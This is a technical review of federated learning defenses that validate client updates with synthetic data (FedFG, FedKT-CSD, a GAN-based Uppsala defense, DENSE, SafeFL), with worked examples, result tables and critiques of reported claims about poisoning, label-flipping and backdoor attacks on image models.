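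PDGAN also needs auxiliary data on the server, so the server still has to get data from somewhere. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) argues that relying on external validation data undermines privacy, and trains a generator using only the global model. Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) add in *FedFG* that defenses with a generator on the server can be unstable when clients' data is non-IID.

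### The privacy cost of reconstruction

More accurate reconstructions from PDGAN reveal more about the clients. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) classes GAN reconstruction as an attack on federated learning. Four of PDGAN's six researchers had worked on such an attack in *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), in which a malicious participant used a GAN to imitate other participants' data and then used the imitations to poison the global model. The poisoned model reached more than 80% accuracy on both its normal task and the attacker's.

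A server is even better placed than a client to reconstruct data. Wei, Zhang and colleagues note in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* that most attacks that recover training examples from updates require control of the server. PDGAN's operator has that control and reconstructs data as part of normal training.

How much this reveals about individuals depends on what each class represents. A reconstructed handwritten 7 may show a typical 7 that no one person wrote. In a face-recognition model where each class is one person, a reconstructed example would show that person's face. With medical scans of a rare disease, a class may contain scans from only a few patients, so a typical example could closely resemble one patient's scan.

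The usual privacy protections also interfere with the defense. Secure aggregation hides the individual models that PDGAN needs to test. Adding noise to each update for differential privacy would make users' data harder to reconstruct, but it would also make the validation pictures worse. Because the defense depends on reconstructing that data from the updates, an operator who uses it cannot promise users that their updates reveal little about their data.

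### FedFG: sharing a generator of features

In FedFG, the generators produce image features instead of pictures. Each client splits its image classification model into an extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and what Wang and colleagues call the classifier, which predicts a class from those features. The client keeps the extractor and trains a generator to produce similar features for each class. It then sends the server only the generator and the classifier.

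The generator uses flow matching, which learns to move random points towards real data. During training, the client pairs a random point h₀ with a real feature h₁ and picks a point between them, hₜ = t h₁ + (1 − t) h₀, plus a little noise. The network takes this point, the class label and t as inputs and learns to predict the direction h₁ − h₀. If the random point is −1 and the real feature is 3, the point a quarter of the way along is 0 before noise, and the direction is +4. To create a new feature, the generator starts from a random point and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

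In each round, the server first averages all the clients' generators and uses the result to create labelled features. It then gives these features to every client's classifier and applies two tests:

- The accuracy test divides a classifier's accuracy by the sum of all the clients' accuracies. The server rejects the client if this share is below 1/(2N) for N clients, which means its accuracy is less than half the average.
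- The outlier test measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the other clients' predictions, on average. The server rejects the client if this distance is unusually large. If the median distance is 0.10 and the typical deviation from it is 0.01, the limit is about 0.144.

The server averages the generators and classifiers of the remaining clients, giving more weight to accurate ones, and sends the result back to everyone.

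Wang and colleagues tested FedFG with ten clients that took part in every round. The table shows accuracy with non-IID data when three of the ten began attacking in round 20.

| Task | Attack | Plain averaging (%) | Median (%) | FedFG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reversed updates | 9.0 | 38.3 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | Updates that pull the average against honest clients | 9.0 | 83.9 | 89.9 |
| MNIST | Enlarged updates towards a bad model | 10.5 | 85.2 | 89.7 |
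| Fashion-MNIST | Reversed updates | 10.1 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Updates that pull the average against honest clients | 10.1 | 68.3 | 77.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Enlarged updates towards a bad model | 10.1 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reversed updates | 9.5 | 18.0 | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updates that pull the average against honest clients | 10.4 | 40.1 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Enlarged updates towards a bad model | 9.7 | 39.9 | 52.2 |

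FedFG's weak point is that the server averages the generators before rejecting any clients, so attackers help make the test data. After the first round, each client's weight in this average depends on its previous accuracy. If seven honest clients score 90% and three attackers score 10%, the attackers' combined weight falls from 30% to about 5%. But an attacker whose classifier scores well keeps almost its full weight.

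The first rounds are the most dangerous because the server has no earlier scores to rely on. When attackers reversed their updates from the first round, FedFG failed on non-IID MNIST with 30% malicious clients, though it withstood the other early attacks tested. None of the attacks was a backdoor or used a generator designed to make a poisoned classifier look accurate.

FedFG protects the clients' images better than PDGAN. Wang and colleagues used two known attacks to try to recover training images from what clients send. The recovered images closely resembled the originals with plain averaging, but looked almost like noise with FedFG. This is evidence that FedFG resists those two attacks, not a guarantee like the one differential privacy provides.

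The design suits a group of organisations better than phones. Each client trains an extra network and keeps its own extractor between rounds. A phone that takes part only once would lack a well-trained extractor, so the shared classifier would be of little use to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computing and communication may be a problem with many clients.

### Federated conditional GANs and visible damage

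Clients can also train an ordinary conditional GAN together and let the server generate whole pictures. In Jin and Li's version, each client trains a generator and a discriminator but sends only the generator, because the discriminator processes private pictures directly.

Jin and Li tested this with four simulated hospitals, using photos of skin lesions and chest X-rays. One malicious hospital added a small patch to all its training pictures. Its discriminator learned to recognise real pictures by the patch alone, so its generator got no useful feedback, and averaging the hospitals' models spread the damage to the others. The generated skin photos scored up to 54% worse on a measure of visual difference from real pictures.

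In their defense, FedDetect, each client reports its generator's loss, and the server gradually reduces the weight of clients whose losses are unusual. The defense depends on honest reports, and Jin and Li justify this by assuming that hospitals run trusted software. An operator could also notice this attack by looking at the pictures, which were visibly distorted.

### Flipping labels in a conditional GAN

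A harder attack to notice changes the labels and leaves the pictures intact. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies malicious clients that relabel pictures of one class, the source, as another class, the target. If they relabel 3s as "2", the shared generator sometimes draws a clear 3 when the server requests a 2.

The attack's strength depends on five quantities. A fraction α of clients are malicious, and each relabels a fraction p of its source pictures. It can also give these pictures r times the normal weight in training, which is called oversampling. The source and target classes make up fractions Πs and Πt of the data. The amount of poisoned data added to the target class is

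Δ = α p r Πs

and the contaminated share of that class is

β = Δ / (Πt + Δ)

With ten equal classes, Πs and Πt are both 0.1. If 10% of clients are malicious and relabel all their source pictures without oversampling, Δ is 0.01 and β is 0.01/0.11, or 0.091. Fivefold oversampling raises Δ to 0.05 and β to 0.05/0.15, or 0.333. If the generator reproduces the mixture it trained on, a tenth of the clients can make a third of the pictures it generates for the label "2" show 3s.

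Shah and Ghosh write this mixture as P̃t = (1 − β) Pt + β Ps, where Pt and Ps are the true distributions of the target and source classes. They compare distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For small β, they derive two approximations:

KL(Ps ‖ P̃t) ≈ KL(Ps ‖ Pt) − β χ²

KL(Pt ‖ P̃t) ≈ (β²/2) χ²

Here χ² is another measure of the difference between the two true classes. The first formula describes confusion, because the poisoned "2"s move closer to real 3s in proportion to β. The second describes how far the "2"s move from real 2s, which depends on β². It has no linear term in β because contamination makes some pictures more likely and others less likely, and these changes cancel to first order.

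As a toy example, suppose a digit's only feature is whether it has a flat base, which 80% of 2s and 20% of 3s have. As β goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, the divergence between 3s and the poisoned "2"s falls from 0.83 to 0.64 to 0.49. The deviation from true 2s rises from 0 to 0.010 to 0.036, so doubling β almost quadruples it. A small attack can therefore cause noticeable confusion while barely changing the target class.

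### What the measurements show

Shah and Ghosh trained conditional GANs with 50 simulated clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST divided by writer. On FEMNIST, malicious clients relabelled all their 3s as "2". The server used plain averaging with no defense. The table shows their estimates of the two KL divergences.

| Malicious clients | β, no oversampling | Divergence from 3s | Deviation from 2s | β, fivefold oversampling | Divergence from 3s | Deviation from 2s |
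|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 220.99 | 0.38 | 0 | 220.99 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.091 | 222.87 | 39.87 | 0.333 | 201.30 | 33.40 |
| 20% | 0.167 | 223.43 | 22.97 | 0.500 | 190.04 | 38.40 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 155.72 | 39.89 | 0.714 | 161.63 | 41.11 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 141.67 | 82.09 | 0.833 | 108.68 | 79.82 |

The table does not support Shah and Ghosh's conclusion that the deviation grows roughly with β². Without oversampling, the deviation jumps from 0.38 to 39.87 at β = 0.091, then falls to 22.97 at β = 0.167. Quadratic growth would have more than tripled it between those two values of β. From β = 0.091 to β = 0.5, quadratic growth would increase the deviation about thirtyfold, but it only doubles. MNIST and CIFAR-10 show the same early jump and fall.

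The theory also predicts that two attacks with the same β have the same effect, but at β = 0.5 the measured deviation is 82.09 without oversampling and 38.40 with it. The confusion results fit the theory better because the "2"s move closer to 3s as the attack grows, although the first two attacks without oversampling brought them no closer.

The measured deviations are too large to be the quantity in the theory. Genuine 2s still make up a share 1 − β of the mixture, so every picture remains at least 1 − β times as likely as before. The deviation therefore cannot exceed −ln(1 − β), which is 0.095 at β = 0.091, but the measured value is more than 400 times that.

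One likely cause is the estimation method, which multiplies the logarithm of a ratio of distances between pictures by the number of features used to describe each picture. With 400 features, a consistent 10% difference in distances would give a divergence of about 38. The starting value of 0.38 is probably so low because both sets of pictures came from the same clean generator. A second generator trained without attackers might also differ from the first by a large amount, and measuring that difference would show how much of the jump to 39.87 comes from poisoning.

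### What the server could see

A server without real data cannot calculate the deviation, because the deviation measures how far the generated "2"s are from real 2s. If the server had enough real 2s, it could use them as trusted data and would not need the generator. A server without them cannot substitute an early version of the generator unless it knows that the attack had not begun by then.

The same applies to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (lower is better). On FEMNIST with fivefold oversampling, the FID for all classes together rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 as β went from 0 to 0.833. For the target class alone, it rose from 31.7 to 89.4, and was already 47.2 when 10% of clients were malicious.

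A defender could check for this signal in FEMNIST with 62 tests, each comparing the generated images for one class with real examples of that class. Shah and Ghosh argue that the signal would be hard to use because the attacker can choose any pair of classes, and 62 classes form 3,782 ordered pairs, but the defender doesn't need to test every pair. Getting the real examples is harder. For digits, staff could instead look at a page of generated "2"s and spot the 3s. Medical scans would again need a specialist.

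Under the attack in the experiments, a validation test could still favor an honest model over the attacker's. Suppose a third of 100 generated "2"s are really 3s, while all 100 generated "3"s are correct. An honest model matches about 167 of the 200 labels, while one that labels every 3 as "2" matches only 100. However, a fixed threshold like PDGAN's might reject the honest model for its low score on the "2"s.

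Attackers can do more damage by swapping the labels in both directions. Shah and Ghosh's general formula then gives the contaminated share of each class as αr/(1 − α + αr) when the classes are equal in size. With fivefold oversampling, that share exceeds one half when more than a sixth of clients are malicious. A model that swaps 2s and 3s would then score better on the generated data than an honestly trained one. Shah and Ghosh did not test this attack, and filtering the generators on the server would make it harder.

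### FedKT-CSD: sharing noisy class statistics

Clients can help to create synthetic data without training a generator. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, use a public autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a short code and turn the code back into a picture. In their method, FedKT-CSD, the autoencoder never changes, and each client contributes only once:

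1. The client encodes each picture, usually as 128 numbers, and shrinks any code whose length exceeds a fixed limit.
2. For each class, it calculates the sum of the codes, the sum of the products of their entries, and the number of pictures.
3. Secure aggregation adds these figures across clients.
4. The server adds noise to the first two totals for differential privacy and calculates each class's mean and covariance, which describe the typical code and how the codes vary.
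5. It draws new codes from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and decodes them into labelled pictures.

Suppose each code is a single number. One client has the codes 1 and 3, and another has 2 and 6. The clients send sums of 4 and 8, sums of squares of 10 and 40, and counts of 2 and 2. From the totals 12, 50 and 4, the server gets a mean of 3 and a variance of 50/4 − 3² = 3.5. The result would be the same however the four pictures were divided among the clients.

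Hoefler and colleagues trained classifiers entirely on the synthetic pictures and tested them on real ones. The table shows the accuracy.

| Data | 20 clients (%) | 1,000 clients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, satellite images in 10 classes | 80.96 | 81.09 |
| BloodMNIST, blood cells in 8 classes | 75.03 | 75.71 |
| ImageNette, photos in 10 classes | 62.23 | 60.95 |
| CIFAR-100, photos in 100 classes | 29.71 | 28.47 |

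These results are promising for phones, since each client uploads only about 330 kilobytes for ten classes and does no training. The main autoencoder is a 1.2-gigabyte download, but a 9-megabyte alternative reached 76% on EuroSAT and 49% on ImageNette. Hoefler and colleagues did not use the pictures to judge client updates. Judging updates may be easier than training a model, as the small loss from generated pictures in ClipFL suggests.

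The privacy guarantee is weaker than it first appears, because it uses ε = 10, which allows one picture to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. With a stricter guarantee of ε = 1, accuracy on ImageNette fell to about 25%. The main version protects what a picture shows but not which class it belongs to, so with medical images it would not hide how many patients have a disease. Hoefler and colleagues describe an extension that also adds noise to the class counts. Users must still trust the server to add the noise, because it receives the exact totals first. Unlike PDGAN's server, though, it never tries to reconstruct any one client's data.

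### Malicious statistics

FedKT-CSD has no defense against malicious clients. Its threat model covers a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can, and assumes that clients send correct figures. In the small example, a third client could report one picture with a code of −62. The total would become −50 for five pictures, moving the mean from 3 to −10. The limit on code length should prevent this, but each client applies it locally, so an attacker can skip it. Secure aggregation hides the false figure from the server.

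A cryptographic check could keep every client within the limit, but it would not detect wrong labels. If honest clients have 1,000 pictures of 2s and attackers add 500 codes of 3s labelled "2", a third of the class is contaminated. The attackers do not need 500 pictures, because they can repeat one code and report a false count. The server could cap the count for each client, but attackers with many fake accounts could get around the cap.

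Contamination may also be harder to see in FedKT-CSD's pictures than in a GAN's. FedKT-CSD describes each class by a single normal distribution, so a mixture of 2s and 3s would probably produce blends of the two instead of clear 3s. Hoefler and colleagues report that their ImageNette and CIFAR-100 pictures are fairly abstract even without an attack. Staff checking such pictures by eye might not be able to tell whether the labels are right.

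## A generator trained against the global model: the Uppsala defense

FedFG and FedKT-CSD build synthetic data from material that clients prepare for the purpose, so attackers can tamper with that material directly. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor of Uppsala University use only the global model, which the server already has, so clients do nothing beyond their ordinary training. The server trains a generator to make inputs that the global model assigns to chosen classes, then tests each client's model on them. However, the global model is built from earlier client updates, including any malicious ones.

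### The global model as discriminator

The Uppsala defense uses the global model in place of a conditional GAN's discriminator, which would need real pictures. The server freezes the global model and trains only the generator.

The generator G takes random numbers z and a requested label y, and produces a picture. The frozen global model D then gives a probability for each class. The generator's objective is

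min over G: E[ℓ(D(G(z | y)), y)]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability D gives to the requested label. If the server requests a "7" and the global model gives the picture a 0.1 probability of being a 7, the loss is about 2.3. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. Only the generator learns, so the two networks do not compete, despite the method's name.

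### One round and three filters

A round has five steps:

1. The server selects some clients at random and sends them the global model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns it.
3. Meanwhile, the server trains the generator against the global model it sent out and produces a set of labelled samples.
4. The server measures each returned model's accuracy or loss on these samples.
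5. A filter rejects the low-scoring models, and the server combines the rest by averaging or another rule.

Zafar and colleagues tried three filters. The fixed threshold rejects models that score below a preset value. The mean threshold, which they call adaptive, rejects models that score below the round's average. The third filter clusters the scores and rejects the outliers.

If seven honest models score between 0.90 and 0.96 and three malicious models score 0.10, the average is about 0.68, and the mean threshold rejects only the malicious models. If all ten models are honest and score in that same range, the average is about 0.93, and the threshold rejects roughly half of them.

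### Why the samples need not look real

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, separated by decision boundaries. An honest client usually moves these boundaries a little, while an attacker who wants to ruin the model moves them a lot. The server can detect a large move with any inputs that fall in the affected regions, even if those inputs look like noise to a person.

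Suppose each input is a single number, and the global model labels inputs below 5 "A" and those above 5 "B". Real inputs cluster around 2 and 8, and the server's samples are 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. If an honest client moves the boundary to 5.5, its model still labels all six samples correctly. If an attacker moves it to 7.5, the model gets 6 and 7 wrong. A test on typical real inputs would not detect that change.

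Zafar and colleagues say that their samples spread along the decision boundaries in this way, and illustrate it with a model that takes only two numbers as input. But the loss keeps falling as the global model becomes more confident, which pushes samples deeper into a class's region and away from the boundaries. The loss also doesn't reward variety within a class, so a generator could make nearly the same "7" every time. The illustration is weak evidence of variety, because the researchers removed points that lay close together before plotting.

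### Model inversion and DENSE

Optimising inputs until a trained model gives a chosen response is a form of model inversion. More elaborate versions also use traces of the training data stored in the model. *DENSE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for federated learning with a single round of communication. Each client sends a fully trained model, and the server trains a generator against the average output of these models. The server then uses the generated images to train a global model to copy the clients' combined predictions, which is a form of data-free knowledge distillation.

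The generator's loss in DENSE has three parts:

L = L_CE + λ₁ L_BN + λ₂ L_div

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, as in the Uppsala defense. L_BN compares the generated pictures with the averages and variances that batch normalisation layers store during training:

L_BN = (1/m) Σₖ Σₗ (‖μₗ − μₖ,ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ − σ²ₖ,ₗ‖)

Here m is the number of clients, μₗ and σ²ₗ are the average and variance that a batch of generated pictures produces at layer l, and μₖ,ₗ and σ²ₖ,ₗ are the values stored in client k's model. Suppose a layer has a stored average of 0.4 and a stored variance of 1.0. If the generated pictures give 0.9 and 1.5, that layer adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the client's sum. Lowering this loss brings the pictures' effect on the network closer to that of the real training data.

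Zhang and colleagues observed that pictures made with the first two parts of the loss tend to lie far from the decision boundaries, so L_div rewards pictures on which the clients' models and the new global model disagree. The table shows the new global model's accuracy with different parts of the loss.

| Generator's loss | CIFAR-10 (%) | SVHN, house numbers (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
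| All three parts | 62.19 | 80.03 | 42.07 |
| Without stored statistics | 61.05 | 78.36 | 39.89 |
| Without the disagreement term | 59.18 | 77.59 | 39.14 |
| Cross-entropy only | 53.12 | 73.11 | 36.47 |

The Uppsala defense uses only the cross-entropy loss, which was the weakest option in DENSE on all three datasets. Judging client models may be less demanding than training a new one, so relying on this loss alone could do less harm here. Matching stored statistics would work only for networks with batch normalisation layers. The ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10 has these layers, but the small LeNet-5 used for the other datasets normally does not.

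### Results when clients have similar data

Zafar and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds, and used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 30% of the clients were malicious. They attacked in every round that they joined, using one of four methods:

- Noise: each attacker adds the same strong random noise to its update.
- Wrong labels: attackers shift every label by one class, so that 0 becomes 1, and multiply the resulting update by four.
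- Reversed updates: attackers reverse their updates and multiply them by five.
- Opposing updates: attackers estimate the average honest update and send a scaled copy that points the other way.

All four attacks are meant to ruin the whole model. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data and 30% of them were malicious. The geometric median represents the existing robust rules. None of the others tested beat it by more than two percentage points, except a variant of Krum that reached 30% accuracy under opposing updates.

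| Method | No attack (%) | Noise (%) | Wrong labels (%) | Reversed updates (%) | Opposing updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88 | 11 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric median | 89 | 13 | 86 | 76 | 10 |
| Fixed threshold | 56 | 56 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| Mean threshold | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Clustering | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

With either the mean threshold or clustering, the model lost almost no accuracy under any attack, and both filters caught essentially all the malicious updates. Results were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both filters also worked well when the clients' class mixes differed moderately. In that setting, the mean threshold reached 85% to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same share of attackers.

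The fixed threshold also rejected every malicious update on CIFAR-10, but only because it rejected nearly everything. It accepted 3% of honest updates, which would be about 60 of the 2,000 sent in a run with no attackers. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every dataset.

The mean threshold also rejected 40% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 when there were no attackers, compared with 4% when 30% of clients were malicious. With 10% attackers, about a third of rounds contain none by chance, and any update the filter rejects in those rounds is honest. This does little harm when clients have similar data, because a few clients can stand in for the rest.

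### Collapse when clients' data differs sharply

In the hardest setting, the examples of each class were concentrated in about ten of the 100 clients, so a typical client had mostly examples from one or two classes. The table again shows accuracy when 30% of clients are malicious.

| Task | Method | No attack (%) | Noise (%) | Wrong labels (%) | Reversed updates (%) | Opposing updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
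| MNIST | Geometric median | 99 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 11 |
| MNIST | Mean threshold | 98 | 91 | 11 | 98 | 98 |
| MNIST | Clustering | 98 | 96 | 11 | 98 | 11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Geometric median | 86 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mean threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clustering | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Geometric median | 61 | 12 | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean threshold | 71 | 67 | 62 | 41 | 67 |
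| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 73 | 68 | 49 | 24 | 66 |

On CIFAR-10, the mean threshold did better than the geometric median in every column. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached only 10% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, even with no attackers. Plain averaging reached 85% with the same clients, so the filter caused the failure. Zafar and colleagues write that their adaptive filters keep high accuracy in this setting and that the defense doesn't reduce accuracy when all clients are honest, but their Fashion-MNIST results contradict both claims.

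The filter failed by rejecting honest clients. With no attack, the mean threshold rejected 64% of honest updates on Fashion-MNIST and clustering rejected 74%. Clustering did better under one attack than under none, reaching 83% when 30% of clients sent opposing updates. In that case it rejected only 3% of honest updates, probably because the attackers' scores were so low that the honest clients formed a single group.

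### Uninformative samples in early rounds

Training starts from a global model with random parameters, so a picture that this model labels "7" is an arbitrary pattern. An honest client that learns to recognise real digits will probably label such patterns differently, which lowers its score. A client that returns the global model unchanged would score almost perfectly, because the server trained the generator to suit that model.

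This did no lasting harm when clients had similar data. Honest models probably changed in similar ways, and the attacks were crude enough to score even lower. When clients' data differs sharply, a client whose photos are mostly of sneakers may return a model that labels nearly everything "sneaker", which would match only about a tenth of a balanced set of samples. If the filter then favors the models that learned least, the global model stays poor and the next round's samples are no better. This would explain the collapse on Fashion-MNIST, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

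An operator could start from a model trained on public data, so that the generator's first samples are useful for validation. It could also turn the filter on after some rounds of ordinary training, but the filter would not block attacks during those rounds.

### Judging updates by the model they train

The test measures agreement with the previous global model, so it is useful only while that model is mostly right. Suppose attackers have already trained the model to swap 2s and 3s. When the server requests a "2", the generator produces an image that the model classifies as "2", but the image may have the features of a 3. An honest client that labels it "3" loses points and an attacker who preserves the swap gains them, so the defense would help keep the swap in place.

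Zafar and colleagues cite proofs that rules which only combine the clients' updates have an unavoidable error that grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest updates. They argue that synthetic data avoids this limit. But the synthetic samples depend only on the global model and random numbers, so they contain no outside evidence about the right answers. The samples can carry information from earlier rounds into the current one, which helps if those rounds were mostly honest. SafeFL, a related defense, extends this idea by using several successive global models.

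The researchers assume that attackers may know the defense, but none of the four attacks uses that knowledge. Every client receives the global model, so an attacker could train a similar generator and adjust a malicious update until it passed.

### Backdoors

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* went through three versions in 2025. The latest, from September, leaves backdoor attacks to future work, but an earlier version tested one with 30% malicious clients, with poor results. The table shows the shares of malicious and honest updates that three filters rejected when clients' data differed less.

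| Filter | MNIST, malicious (%) | MNIST, honest (%) | Fashion-MNIST, malicious (%) | Fashion-MNIST, honest (%) | CIFAR-10, malicious (%) | CIFAR-10, honest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Clustering | 5 | 14 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Median threshold | 67 | 40 | 20 | 59 | 3 | 61 |

Another adaptive filter caught 93% of the malicious updates on MNIST, but only 3% on CIFAR-10. The median threshold did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, rejecting most honest updates and almost no malicious ones. The backdoored models must usually have agreed with the samples better than honest models did. They may have stayed close to the previous global model on inputs without the trigger, or that model may already have contained the backdoor.

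A generator that reproduces a model's faults can also help find them. *FilterFL* (2025) uses two conditional GANs on the server to extract what the global model has newly learned and keep backdoored client models out of the average. It relies on the observation that generators learn backdoor features more easily than normal ones. Lancaster University's *Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also reports better protection against backdoors with synthetic data.

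### Cost and suitability for phones

The server trains the generator again each round, against that round's global model. Zafar and colleagues found that this takes the most steps early on, when the global model changes quickly, and more steps when clients' data differs. On CIFAR-10, the early rounds needed up to several thousand steps. If each step used 100 images, 1,000 steps would pass 100,000 images through the global model every round. The number of clients doesn't affect the amount of computation this training takes, and the server can do it while waiting for their updates, but testing the returned models takes longer with more clients.

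Phones need no extra software or downloads, and no phone has to take part more than once. However, the server must see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The researchers note that they assumed reliable clients and synchronised rounds, whereas real devices may be slow or drop out. They tested the defense only on small images. It would be harder to apply to a keyboard model, because a generator can make small changes to pixels but not to words.

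### What the samples may reveal

The generator has no access to client data, so its samples can't reveal more than the global model already does. If the operator trained that model with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the samples, because further processing cannot weaken it. Without that guarantee, the model may hold details of individual users' data, and a generator could reproduce them in recognisable form.

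Making the samples more realistic would increase this risk. DENSE matches statistics from each client's own model, which can reveal more about a client than an average over many clients. A generated picture can carry information about the training data even if it looks unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues show generated pictures that look unlike the original CIFAR-10 and SVHN images and argue that this makes leaks less likely, but they leave formal privacy protections to future work.

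## Data distilled from successive global models: SafeFL

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose SafeFL in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*. It makes test data from the changes between successive versions of the global model, whereas the Uppsala defense trains its generator against one version at a time. The server saves the global model in each early round, then makes 100 artificial examples that would train a model along roughly the same path. For the rest of training, it tests every client's model on these examples. Clients do no extra work, but as in the Uppsala defense, the test data can inherit errors from earlier updates.

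### Matching a training trajectory

SafeFL makes its examples by dataset distillation, which optimises a small artificial dataset so that training on it has nearly the same effect as training on the real data. According to the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), earlier methods matched the effect of single training steps. Trajectory matching, introduced in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), matches the effect of many steps. A trajectory is the series of parameter values a model passes through during training. The artificial examples don't have to look real, as long as they move a model along the same trajectory as the real data would.

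Suppose a model has one parameter, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of the training examples. One client holds the number 5 and another holds 11, so the average is 8. Starting from 0, the global model moves to 4 in the first round and 6 in the second. The server searches for one artificial example x that also takes a model from 0 to 6 in two steps. Two steps of training on x take the model from 0 to 0.75x, so x = 4 leads to 3, and the squared distance from the target is 9. Raising x shrinks this distance until it reaches zero at x = 8. Neither client holds an 8, but training on it has the same effect as training on both clients' data.

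The original method records trajectories by training models on the real data, which a federated server can't do. But the server already has one trajectory, because it produces a new global model every round. Pi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this trajectory in *DYNAFED* to help with non-IID data, without considering attackers. Their server saved the first 20 global models, distilled a dataset from them and trained the global model on it after each later round. When clients' data differed most, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39% to 66%. The distilled images were unrecognisable, but they reproduced the saved trajectory about twice as closely as the same number of real images did. Dou and colleagues make their data the same way but use it to judge clients.

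### Making the 100 examples

SafeFL's server works in six steps:

1. In each early round, it sorts the clients' models into clusters, averages the models in the largest cluster and saves the result as the next global model. It collects 25 or 30 models, depending on the task.
2. It sets up 100 artificial examples with inputs X and labels Y.
3. It picks a saved model w(α) at random, along with the model w(α+Δ) from Δ = 15 rounds later.
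4. It trains a copy of w(α) on the artificial examples for 15 steps, which gives a model ŵ.
5. It changes X and Y slightly to bring ŵ closer to w(α+Δ).
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 between 5,000 and 10,000 times.

The objective is

min over X, Y: ‖ŵ − w(α+Δ)‖²

which is the squared distance from the example above, added up over all the model's parameters. The server adjusts the labels as well as the inputs, so an example can belong partly to several classes. This matters for Tiny-ImageNet, a photo collection with 200 classes, where 100 examples can't include one for every class.

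With 25 saved models, the starting point is always one of the first ten, and the target is one of the last ten. The examples therefore describe only the beginning of the 1,500 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. This may suit such a small set of examples, since *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that matching early trajectories becomes harmful only as the number of images per class grows. However, a single trajectory is little to work from. The original method stored 200, as *TGDD* (2025) points out.

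The server makes the dataset once and never updates it, so attackers who join later can't change it. But an attack that distorts the early rounds affects every later test.

### Two rules for rejecting clients

After the early rounds, the server measures the loss of each client's model on the 100 examples. The median rule accepts models whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with a lower loss. The clustering rule groups the models by loss, accepts the largest group and averages its models equally. Both rules reject a model only for the current round.

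In the one-parameter example, let the loss be the squared distance from 8. The honest clients start from a global model of 6 and return 5.5 and 8.5, with losses of 6.25 and 0.25. An attacker who returns −6 has a loss of 196. The median rule rejects the attacker, but the second honest client gets 25 times the weight of the first because weights are inversely proportional to the loss. A client whose data differs from the distilled examples therefore loses influence even when the server accepts its update.

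The published formula for these weights appears to contain a mistake. It divides each accepted client's inverse loss by the total of the inverse losses for all clients, including rejected ones. If the losses are similar, the accepted half's weights add up to about 0.5, which would roughly halve the global model's parameters every round. The total should presumably include only the accepted clients.

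### Reported results

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10 with 100 clients, on FEMNIST with 300 and on Tiny-ImageNet with 400. In the main tests, every client took part in every round, and the 30% that were malicious attacked each time.

The Trim attack is designed to make the model inaccurate. The Scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the update, and DBA splits the backdoor trigger among several attackers. Two mixed attacks each combine DBA with one of the others. The adaptive attacker knows all the clients' models and the server's method. The table shows detection accuracy, the share of clients that the server correctly classified as honest or malicious, on CIFAR-10.

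| Attack | FLTrust (%) | BackdoorIndicator (%) | FedREDefense (%) | SafeFL, median rule (%) | SafeFL, clustering rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 95 | 78 | 94 | 100 |
| Trim | 85 | 73 | 85 | 90 | 100 |
| Scaling | 75 | 94 | 87 | 91 | 100 |
| DBA | 80 | 100 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| Trim and DBA | 88 | 78 | 76 | 91 | 96 |
| Scaling and DBA | 76 | 94 | 85 | 95 | 98 |
| Adaptive | 70 | 71 | 85 | 89 | 95 |

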